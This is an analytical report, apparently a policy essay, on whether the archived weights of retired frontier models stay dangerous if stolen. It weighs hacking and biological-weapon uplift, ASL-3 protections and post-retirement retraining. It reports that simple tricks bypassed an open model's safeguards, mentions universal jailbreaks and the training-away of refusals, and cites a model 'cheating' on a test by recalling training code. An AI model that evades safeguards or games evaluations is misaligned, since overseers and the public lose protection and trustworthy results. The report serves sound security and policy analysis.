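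That is 2.8 points below CAISI's figure for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because Z.ai measured the 54.4% itself and CAISI ran its own version of the test. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 differ by nearly as much between two of its publications, so a 2.8-point gap means little. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

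Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has reason to stress the dangers of unguarded models. But it has less reason to overstate a rival's abilities, which makes the finding more credible. The headline of Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, is a little more cautious, and "nears" seems more accurate.

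GLM-5.3 was further behind closed models on broader tests. On Epoch's hacking index, it matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counted from its announcement, that was January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, each requiring a chain of dependent steps. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but the company had seen closed models begin the same kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

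When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source programs, the model drew on code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Remembering the original code makes a planted change easier to spot, so scores on this test may overstate how well the model would do on software it has never seen. Irregular has observed the same behavior in closed models, so it is unclear how this affects the gap between open and closed models.

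No open-weight model had clearly matched Mythos Preview by early December 2026. GLM-5.3 was close to it at turning a known flaw into an attack and probably behind at long operations. A thief who mainly wants attack code would now gain little by stealing Mythos Preview instead of using an open model. The gain may still be considerable for a thief who wants a model to work through a whole network unaided, so Anthropic has good reason to keep the weights under strong protection even after the model retires.

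The best closed models are now far ahead of Mythos Preview. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run. However, AISI tested them with their hacking safeguards switched off, so the public versions are at best a partial substitute for the stolen file.

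### Defenders repair what an old model can find

An archived model can also become less dangerous for hacking because its targets improve. If defenders use the model to find and fix flaws in a piece of software, a thief who runs a stolen copy of the model on that software a year later will find fewer flaws.

In February 2026, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in Firefox, more than all sources had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. After gaining access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase to both stronger models and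 better techniques for directing them and filtering their reports. Across all the software in Project Glasswing, defenders had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by September, though not all of these had necessarily been fixed.

Patching should reduce the hazard from an old model more than from a new one. Defenders who search with a newer model will find most of the flaws the old one could have found, plus some harder ones, so the flaws left in updated software will tend to be ones the old model can't find. But new code brings new flaws, including some that are easy to find, so this works only if developers keep checking the code they write.

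An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that a stolen model can find, and each run has a 1% chance of finding any given one. The attacker will then find at least one flaw in about 63% of runs. If defenders repair 90 of the flaws, that drops to about 10%, but ten runs bring the attacker's chance back up to 63%. The repairs mean the attacker needs ten times as many runs for the same chance of success, but they don't prevent the attack.

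### Slow updates and machines that nobody updates

A security patch protects only the people who install it. Until they do, it can help attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. This used to take an expert a lot of work. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It did the same for 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and each of those attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. With their safeguards off, Anthropic's publicly available models could also build such attacks, but they built fewer.

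Open-weight models can now also turn security fixes into attacks. Firefox's source code is public, so a fix can appear there before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on six Firefox releases from such fixes. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 to produce.

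Browsers usually update themselves within days or weeks, but much equipment does not. A commentator quoted in *Alert*, a SecureWorld article about GLM-5.2, expects cheap attack tools to do the most harm to systems such as old security cameras, door-access panels and heating controls. Their owners often don't know exactly what they have installed and seldom update it, so any flaw that Opus 4.5 could have found in such a camera in 2025 may still be there in 2035.

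This is a strong objection to relying on patches, but it does not make a stolen copy of Opus 4.5 valuable again, because an attacker can use GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 against the same camera for free. Slow patching keeps the absolute risk high, but the archived file adds almost nothing to it. The people at risk need updates, replacement equipment or a network that keeps the camera off the internet, and better security for Anthropic's archive would not help them.

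Mythos Preview would give a thief an advantage as long as it can do things that open models cannot. That advantage is smaller where software is up to date, because defenders have had months to repair the flaws it finds. On equipment that nobody updates, the thief would get the full benefit of whatever lead the model still has, until an open-weight model catches up.

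## Claude Opus 4: a retired model protected because of biological weapons risk

Developers can send a software fix to hundreds of millions of people within days, which is one reason an old model becomes less useful to hackers. Nothing comparable exists for disease, so biological weapons are the best argument for guarding some old weights indefinitely. Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case. Anthropic released it on May 22, 2025, with stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model, because it could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training get such weapons. Anthropic retired the model on June 15, 2026, and keeps the weights. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 the next day.

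### What ASL-3 covers

AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a set of protections that Anthropic defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In 2025, a model met the threshold for ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic focuses on biological weapons because a pandemic could do the most harm.

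Anthropic's earlier models had only ASL-2 protections. According to *Activating ASL3 Protections*, these include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and defending its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 strengthens the safeguards on the public service and the security of the weights.

On the public service, separate language models called classifiers scan what users send and what Opus 4 writes, and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also searches past conversations for abuse, pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and exempts some vetted organisations. The safeguards are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of writing prompts that reliably defeat all of a system's safeguards. These measures serve no purpose once a model has retired and has no users.

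The security measures still matter after retirement. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 controls the company added. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which gives the company time to notice a theft because the files are so large. In a hypothetical case, copying one terabyte at 10 megabits per second would take more than nine days.

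Anthropic designed this security to stop most attackers, but not all:

| ASL-3 security is meant to stop | It is not meant to stop |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and terrorist organisations | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
| Corporate spies | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources |
| State-sponsored hackers using broad, untargeted methods | Insiders working for a state |
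| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |

Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. That expectation is plausible for a state that already employs weapons scientists. But a state that stole the model file could lose it or pass it on, possibly to the novices Anthropic had in mind.

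Anthropic widened the exception for insiders on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. According to the policy's changelog, the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. That reasoning made sense for a model on sale, but it fits a retired one poorly. Nobody can jailbreak a model that no longer answers requests, so theft becomes the main way for the public to get an unguarded copy. A single employee with access could give it to everyone by posting the file online.

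### Why Anthropic could not rule out the risk

Anthropic never established that Opus 4 needed the stricter ASL-3 protections. Its policy required them for any model that it could not show to be far enough below the threshold. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that the company's chief scientist thought the newest models might help would-be terrorists engineer a pandemic. The published evidence supported that possibility but not much more.

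The most direct evidence came from a planning trial described in the Opus 4 system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% on average, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the internet group's score. Every participant's plan had critical failures.

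Anthropic's analysis had set the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times the internet group's score and the threshold for significant additional risk at 5 times. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger. This was reasonable because the groups were small and each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. No result in this trial could have reached the higher threshold, because the internet group scored 25% and even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as high.

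Graders gave the 63% score to documents, so it is not the probability of making a weapon. Anthropic calls such trials much weaker evidence than real attempts, which also require materials, practical skill and persistence.

Opus 4's other test results were mixed. It scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks. A score above 0.8 pointed to ASL-3, while one below 0.5 would have cleared the model. It outperformed experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the model over three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

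Evaluators could learn little more from multiple-choice tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that AI models have rapidly approached perfect scores on most public tests of this kind. On a harder one, the Virology Capabilities Test, experts averaged 22.1%, and even Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten them. Such results show that a model knows a lot of biology, but not whether a novice could use that knowledge.

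### What novices can do with a model's help

Two larger studies tested that. The first, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The 4.16-fold improvement that Zhang and colleagues report is a ratio of odds, and accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half. They could compare the novices with experts who had no AI on four of the eight sets of problems, and the novices with AI did better on three of those four.

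AI did not help novices on one long virology task, where they scored 53% with it and 58% without it. The researchers suspect that the AI had less to add because they had given every participant the most important scientific paper on the subject. If so, much of the benefit on the other tasks came from finding and explaining published knowledge, which many models can do. Opus 4 came out halfway through the study and only 11% of participants used it, so the results are about 2025 AI models in general. The models' safeguards made little difference, as about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past them.

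The second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4. Participants spent eight weeks of summer 2025 on five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. The models ran without safety classifiers, as they would for someone who had stolen them.

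The study found no significant difference in its main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the study could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

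Their other measurements suggest that AI helped a little. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have had no effect or even slightly lowered a novice's chance of success, but it probably did not triple it.

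| Study | Without AI | With AI | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, planning trial | 25% | 63% (Opus 4) | Average grade for a written plan |
| Zhang and colleagues | about 5% | over 17% | Correct answers on a computer |
| Hong and colleagues, three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | People who completed all three in the laboratory |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | People who completed the task in the laboratory |

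AI helped much more with writing and answering questions than with physical work. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may be unable to tell when a model is wrong or to think of the right follow-up question. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because watching someone work teaches manual skills better than text does. People who used the models more were no better at growing cells.

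The laboratory study is the better guide to what a novice could have done with a stolen copy of Opus 4 in 2025, though it leaves out obstacles that a real attacker would face. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, so more experienced users might have gained more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

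Even newer models leave serious mistakes in novel plans and protocols. *RSP Evaluations*, by hugobowne, summarises a later virology trial from an Anthropic system card. Participants made an average of 6.6 critical errors with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview.

### The argument that the danger never fades

The case for guarding Opus 4 however far other models advance can be set out in five steps:

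1. A novice who wants a biological weapon has to complete a series of difficult steps, and these do not get harder because a stronger AI model exists.
2. Opus 4 makes some of the steps easier, and a stored copy will give the same help in 20 years.
3. Vaccines, screening and detection improve too slowly to cancel out that help.
4. A successful attack could kill so many people that even a small increase in its likelihood matters.
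5. The weights of Opus 4 will therefore stay dangerous for as long as they exist.

The first step is hard to dispute. Releasing another model does not make the work any harder, though cheaper equipment or stricter suppliers may change how difficult it is.

The second step is true of the file, but the laboratory results suggest that the help is modest. Modest help can still add up over a long process. Suppose an attack has five stages and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a model raises each chance to 60%, the overall chance rises to about 8%, two and a half times as high. However, a single stage that the model cannot help with, such as getting a restricted material, could keep the overall chance near zero.

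On the third step, Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of its policy that there was "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". Unlike a software patch, a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and distributed, and some people will refuse it. Screening DNA orders stops only attackers who buy from companies that screen, and governments have to pay for disease monitoring long before it detects anything. These obstacles slow progress, but 20 years is a long time. If defences do improve, an attacker with Opus 4 will find it harder to succeed in 2046 than in 2026, so it is too strong to say that the model will never become less hazardous.

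The fourth step explains why biology deserves more caution than hacking. Suppose the chance of theft is 1% a year, the stolen model raises an attacker's chance of success by a hundredth of a percentage point over the best alternative, and a successful attack kills a million people. The expected added harm is 0.01 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000, or one death a year for each such attacker. If a successful attack killed 1,000 people instead, the expected harm would be a thousandth of that. If the thief posts the model online, more attackers can use it.

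The argument is sound as a claim about absolute risk, because Opus 4 will probably remain somewhat dangerous for a long time when compared with a world without modern AI. But locking up the model's weights protects people only if attackers cannot get the same help elsewhere.

### Free models probably give as much help

Anthropic's own reasoning supports looking at the alternatives. When it explained why its trials compare people using Claude with people using the internet, Anthropic wrote that the comparison should be with "the most easily accessible alternative". The internet was a sensible choice before good open-weight models existed, but someone planning an attack in late 2026 can also download GLM-5.2.

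GLM-5.2 is probably at least as good as Opus 4 at biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on biology and hacking tasks. Opus 4.7 is about 11 months newer than Opus 4, so a model a few months behind Opus 4.7 has most likely overtaken Opus 4. This is an inference from a news report, which does not indicate that SaferAI tested Opus 4 in that comparison.

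GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks in SaferAI's tests, which were dual-use, meaning the same work could serve medicine or weapons. CAISI found that it answered sensitive biology questions much more often, and in more detail, than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only compliance and detail, so a detailed wrong answer could get full marks. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2's weights can train away its remaining refusals. Someone who stole Opus 4's weights would have to do the same.

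There is less evidence about later open models' abilities in biology, because the outside assessments of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 described above concentrated on hacking. Both models are stronger than GLM-5.2 overall, so they are probably better at biology too. This may not be true of every future release, because a developer can remove dangerous biology from an open model's training data while leaving its other abilities intact. If this became common, open models might stop catching up in biology, and the closed models of 2026 could keep an advantage there for years. Opus 4 would not regain an advantage, because GLM-5.2 has already been released and nobody can recall it.

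The missing evidence is a trial with people. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven leading companies to have reported one. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had reported none. A trial that gave one group of novices GLM-5.2 and another Opus 4 without safeguards would measure the marginal uplift directly. However, it would have to be very large to detect small differences. With 153 people, Hong and colleagues could not tell whether AI had raised or lowered the success rate on the core tasks.

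Anthropic therefore cannot prove that a stolen copy of Opus 4 would add nothing. It would probably add very little, because a novice can already get similar help from a free model that refuses less. The remaining doubt matters because the possible harm is so large. Since nobody needs daily access to a retired model, it makes sense for Anthropic to keep the file under strong security for now, but to put its newer models first if staff or money run short. GLM-5.2's help is a bigger problem than the Opus 4 archive, and only better defences against disease can reduce it.

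### How long Anthropic must protect Opus 4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, treats two kinds of chemical and biological weapons separately. For models that could significantly help people with basic training to get known kinds, the company commits to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. It says it expects to do this regardless of what other companies do, although a February 2026 rewrite made some of its other safety goals depend on its rivals. Under this commitment, an open-weight model that matches Opus 4 would therefore not justify weakening the ASL-3 protections.

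The higher threshold is for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. The policy compares what a well-funded team could do with the model to what it could do without it. A footnote gives one possible baseline for this comparison, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Measured against that fixed baseline, a model cannot fall below the threshold just because better ones appear.

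The current policy has no such footnote for the lower threshold, which is the one relevant to Opus 4. But Anthropic used the same year in the Opus 4 system card, measuring success against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. GLM-5.2 would not change an assessment made on those terms.

Opus 4 could still lose its protection if Anthropic determined that it did not cross the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might turn off a model's ASL-3 measures in that case. The modest laboratory results of Hong and colleagues could support such a decision, because they bear on how much Opus 4 and similar models help a novice in the first place.

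None of these documents states how long a retired model keeps ASL-3 protection. The policy describes safety levels as protections that Anthropic maintains for "existing AI models", which presumably include models in storage. But under the policy, Risk Reports, the assessments that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, have to cover only publicly available models and some that the company uses internally. Anthropic would have to disclose a noteworthy change to a protection described in an earlier report, but it does not have to assess the retired model again. On its deprecations page, Anthropic promises to preserve the weights without specifying a level of security.

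Under the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, a developer should argue that theft of its weights will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If free models already give the same help, a company could make that argument for a retired model's weights even if it barely secured them. Anthropic's own ASL-3 commitment has no such exception, but it is unclear whether it covers archived weights. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights for at least as long as the company exists, so it may have to interpret the ASL-3 commitment for decades.

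## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models: what new training adds to an old model

The laboratory results for Claude Opus 4 show what people could do with the models and methods of 2025. Someone who steals an archived model can also train it further with techniques invented after the developer retired it. For example, in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and used R1's output to retrain six existing open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Some of the retrained models more than doubled their scores on mathematics tests, though they were no larger than before.

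### Retraining on 800,000 worked answers

DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the procedure. DeepSeek gathered problems whose answers a program or another model could check, had an intermediate version of R1 write several solutions to each, and kept only the correct ones. It also threw out solutions that mixed languages or were hard to read. About 600,000 reasoning samples remained, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 on other subjects, such as writing and factual questions. Almost half of the final 804,745 samples were mathematics and about a quarter were programming.

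DeepSeek then fine-tuned the older models, which had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, to imitate these answers, a form of distillation with R1 as the teacher. It did not also train them with reinforcement learning, although it expected that doing so could improve them substantially. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts.

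*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) used one standard procedure to test two of the retrained models and the Qwen models they came from. AIME is an American school competition with 30 hard problems a year, and the other two tests are larger collections of competition problems.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
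| Qwen2.5-Math | 1.5 billion | 11.3% | 5.7% | 51.7% | 26.0% |
| The same, retrained by DeepSeek | 1.5 billion | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 7 billion | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% | 29.0% |
| The same, retrained by DeepSeek | 7 billion | 52.3% | 39.0% | 94.1% | 67.3% |

Some of the gain comes from longer reasoning. In these tests, the original models could write at most 4,096 tokens per answer, and the retrained ones could write up to 32,768. A thief could give a stolen model the same higher limit, so the relevant gain is the combined one from retraining and longer reasoning.

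Coding also improved, from a lower starting score. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smaller Qwen model went from 0% to 16.8% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems graded by running the code. Larger models scored much higher. In DeepSeek's own tests, its retrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 57.2%, compared with 32.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 38.9% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

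### The same model, ten months later

The Chinese social media company Sina Weibo trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, public since September 2024, with newer methods. It first fine-tuned the model to produce many different solutions to a problem, judging each version of the model by whether at least one of several attempts was right. It then picked the versions that did best in algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics and averaged their weights into a single model. Finally, the company used reinforcement learning, focusing on problems the model solved about half the time and giving less weight to those it always or never solved, because it had little to learn from them.

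| The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released in September 2024 | 6.7% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| Retrained by DeepSeek, January 2025 | 28.5% | 22.7% | 16.8% | 15.9% |
| Retrained by Sina Weibo, November 2025 | 80.3% | 74.4% | 55.9% | 46.7% |

These figures come from Xu and colleagues, who took DeepSeek's row from earlier publications, so small differences from the previous table are unsurprising. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first two models were probably losing marks for unusable answers as well as wrong ones. Some of the improvement therefore comes from learning to give usable answers.

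The training used about 3,900 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $7,800 to rent. Xu and colleagues put the equivalent cost for the full R1, with 671 billion parameters, at $294,000. Both are small compared with the cost of building a frontier model from scratch, which someone who steals a model doesn't have to pay.

Test questions sometimes end up in training data, which would inflate the scores. The 2025 problems did not exist when Alibaba released the base model, but they were public before Sina Weibo trained it. Sina Weibo removed training samples that shared a ten-word sequence with a test. Its next model, described in *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), offers better evidence that the ability is real. The company started from another old Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, and tested the result on programming contests held in April and May 2026. The new model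 passed on 123 of 128 first attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed on 111.

That comparison also shows that such scores measure little of what an attacker needs. Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox, and there is no evidence that the small model could find any. Contest problems are short and come with everything needed to solve them, while a break-in requires a long series of steps in an unfamiliar system.

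### What can be added with little effort

A large gain can take far fewer samples than the 800,000 DeepSeek used. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions with worked answers. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from this result that the ability to reason was already latent in the model's weights. If so, an archived model may have abilities its developer never saw in testing, because nobody yet knew how to bring them out.

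Reinforcement learning can also improve an old model without a stronger one to imitate. DeepSeek tried it on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model a month later, so Qwen2-Math-7B could not have learned from such models' output. After DeepSeek's training, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. DeepSeek also got 47.0% on the same test from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists two later methods that improved on this, getting 50.0% and 60.4% from the same starting point. All three scores were below the 72.6% that DeepSeek got by training the 32-billion-parameter model to imitate R1.

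Many published improvements are illusory. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* retested models that other groups had made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's retrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, and most showed no significant gain. One run of a 30-problem test such as AIME 2024 is a poor measure. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports scores between 60% and 80% on that test for the same 32-billion-parameter model. A thief would have to work out which methods are effective enough to be worth using, though published replications make that easier.

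Other methods leave the weights alone and use more computing power on each answer. Muennighoff and colleagues made their model reconsider by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%. That gain is about two problems out of 30 and could be luck. Taking the most common answer from many attempts has a clearer effect, but mainly on models that already reason well. It raised R1 from 79.8% to 86.7% on AIME 2024, while 64 attempts at each problem raised GPT-4o only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

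Xu and colleagues used a more selective form of voting with their 3-billion-parameter model. The model makes 32 attempts at a problem, picks out five key claims from each and tries to refute them. An attempt's vote is the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power, so one failed claim in five cuts the vote from 1 to about 0.33. The answer with the highest total vote is chosen. This raised the model's score on AIME 2026 from 94.3% to 97.1%, slightly above the 95.1% of Claude Opus 4.5, which answered without such voting.

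### Knowledge is harder to add

The same small model scored 70.2% on GPQA Diamond, well behind Opus 4.5's 87.0%, and the voting method added less than three points. Xu and colleagues suggest that a small model can store reasoning procedures but lacks room for a wide range of facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models and concluded that longer reasoning doesn't yet make up for missing facts.

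A retired frontier model is large, so it already contains a great deal of knowledge, and new training may provide what it lacks. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 illustrate this because the company made both from the same base model. R1, which had the newer training, scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 against 39.2% for V3, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond against 59.1%. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of isolated facts, R1 scored 30.1% against 24.9%. On repairing real software, it scored 49.2% against 42.0%, a much smaller gain than in contest programming.

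The models most likely to gain are therefore large ones from before late 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length. Newer retired models have already had much of this training. Anyone who kept a copy of the Mistral model that leaked in January 2024 could have trained it on R1's answers a year later.

New training should improve an old model's attack skills more in hacking than in biology. A computer can check whether a break-in worked, which provides the signal that reinforcement learning needs, but checking a biological protocol takes a laboratory. The gain also depends on the model's original training data. Casper and colleagues report that removing whole fields of science from this data appears to give fairly durable protection against later fine-tuning, while removing narrow topics does not. If a company removed whole fields years ago, new training will improve its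 retired models less in the areas that matter most.

### Free models can have the same training

Almost every experiment described here used open-weight models, so an attacker who learns of a new method can apply it to the best free model straight away, without stealing anything. A stolen model is worth having only if it is still better than the free one after both have had equal training. The experiments therefore give less reason to guard old weights than they would if attackers had nothing else to train.

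Take again an attacker who succeeds 5% of the time with the stolen model and 4% with the best open one. The new gap is the old one plus the stolen model's gain minus the open model's gain. If the chance of theft is 2% a year and a successful attack kills 1,000 people, the expected added harm follows from the formula:

| Invented outcome | Stolen model | Best open model | Marginal uplift | Expected added deaths a year per attacker |
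|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 5% | 4% | 1 point | 0.2 |
| The gap closes | 7% | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| The gap stays the same | 7% | 6% | 1 point | 0.2 |
| The gap widens | 8% | 6% | 2 points | 0.4 |

The open model catches up with the stolen closed model if the closed model's advantage came mainly from better training, since the open model now receives that training too. The gap widens if the stolen model has more knowledge or capacity for the training to build on.

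DeepSeek's experiment gives some evidence that the gap between two models often widens when both get the same training. DeepSeek trained the two Qwen2.5-Math models on the same samples, and the larger one gained more on five of the six tests in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. On OlympiadBench, the gap grew from 3.0 to 14.9 points. It shrank only on MATH-500, where the larger model was close to a perfect score. The models differ in size and come from the same family, so the result may not hold for a stolen model and an open one from different companies. But it shows that two models with similar scores can respond very differently to the same training.

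This weakens the evidence that open models have caught up. When GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 at hacking, both models had only the training their developers had given them, and AISI made no special effort to improve either open model it tested. GLM-5.2 is newer and may have matched Opus 4.5 because better training made up for a weaker base. If so, someone who retrained a stolen copy of Opus 4.5 could make it better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

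Old bases remain usable for years, but an attacker has less and less reason to choose a stolen one as developers publish new open ones. Sina Weibo's 3-billion-parameter model, built on a base from the Qwen2.5 family, scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, compared with 84.0% for Qwen3.5-4B, a slightly larger model from a newer family. However, Qwen3.5-4B scored higher on GPQA Diamond, with 76.2% against 70.2%, and it would probably do better at mathematics too if it received the same training. New training is therefore most likely to make theft worthwhile in the first year or two after a model retires, when open bases may still be weaker than the stolen one.

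### Who can run the result

Longer reasoning costs more, but not enough to deter anyone who can run the model. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's answers averaged 711 tokens. At RAND's figure of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, R1's reasoning would cost under five cents per problem, and 32 attempts would cost under $1.50.

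The hardware is a bigger obstacle. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model the size of R1 take up 671 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1.5 gigabytes for Sina Weibo's first model. Xu and colleagues estimate that a model this small costs 20 to 70 times less to run than the leading large models and can run on a phone. Fine-tuning does not shrink a model, so a retrained copy of a stolen frontier model would still need expensive machines unless the thief used it to train a smaller one.

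As hardware gets cheaper, attackers will be able to run large open models as well as large stolen ones. Progress in small models mainly helps attackers with ordinary computers, who can benefit from it by downloading an open model. For them, the theft of a very large model matters less as small models improve.

### OpenAI trains gpt-oss for the worst case

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers can also fine-tune open-weight models to perform better at harmful tasks, and Casper and colleagues cite research that found variants made for this purpose. To assess this risk, OpenAI tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss-120b before it published the model's weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls the approach malicious fine-tuning.

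OpenAI imagined an attacker who had skilled staff and millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. A group that had stolen a retired model would fit this description well. OpenAI used its best in-house methods to train one version of the model for biology and another for hacking. Neither version refused requests, and OpenAI never released them.

The biology version learned to search the web while working on specialist problems. It improved substantially on many tests, mostly because it no longer refused and used the web better. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and OpenAI's closed model o3 beat it on three of four internal tests. In outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.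 Taking the most common of many answers did not help.

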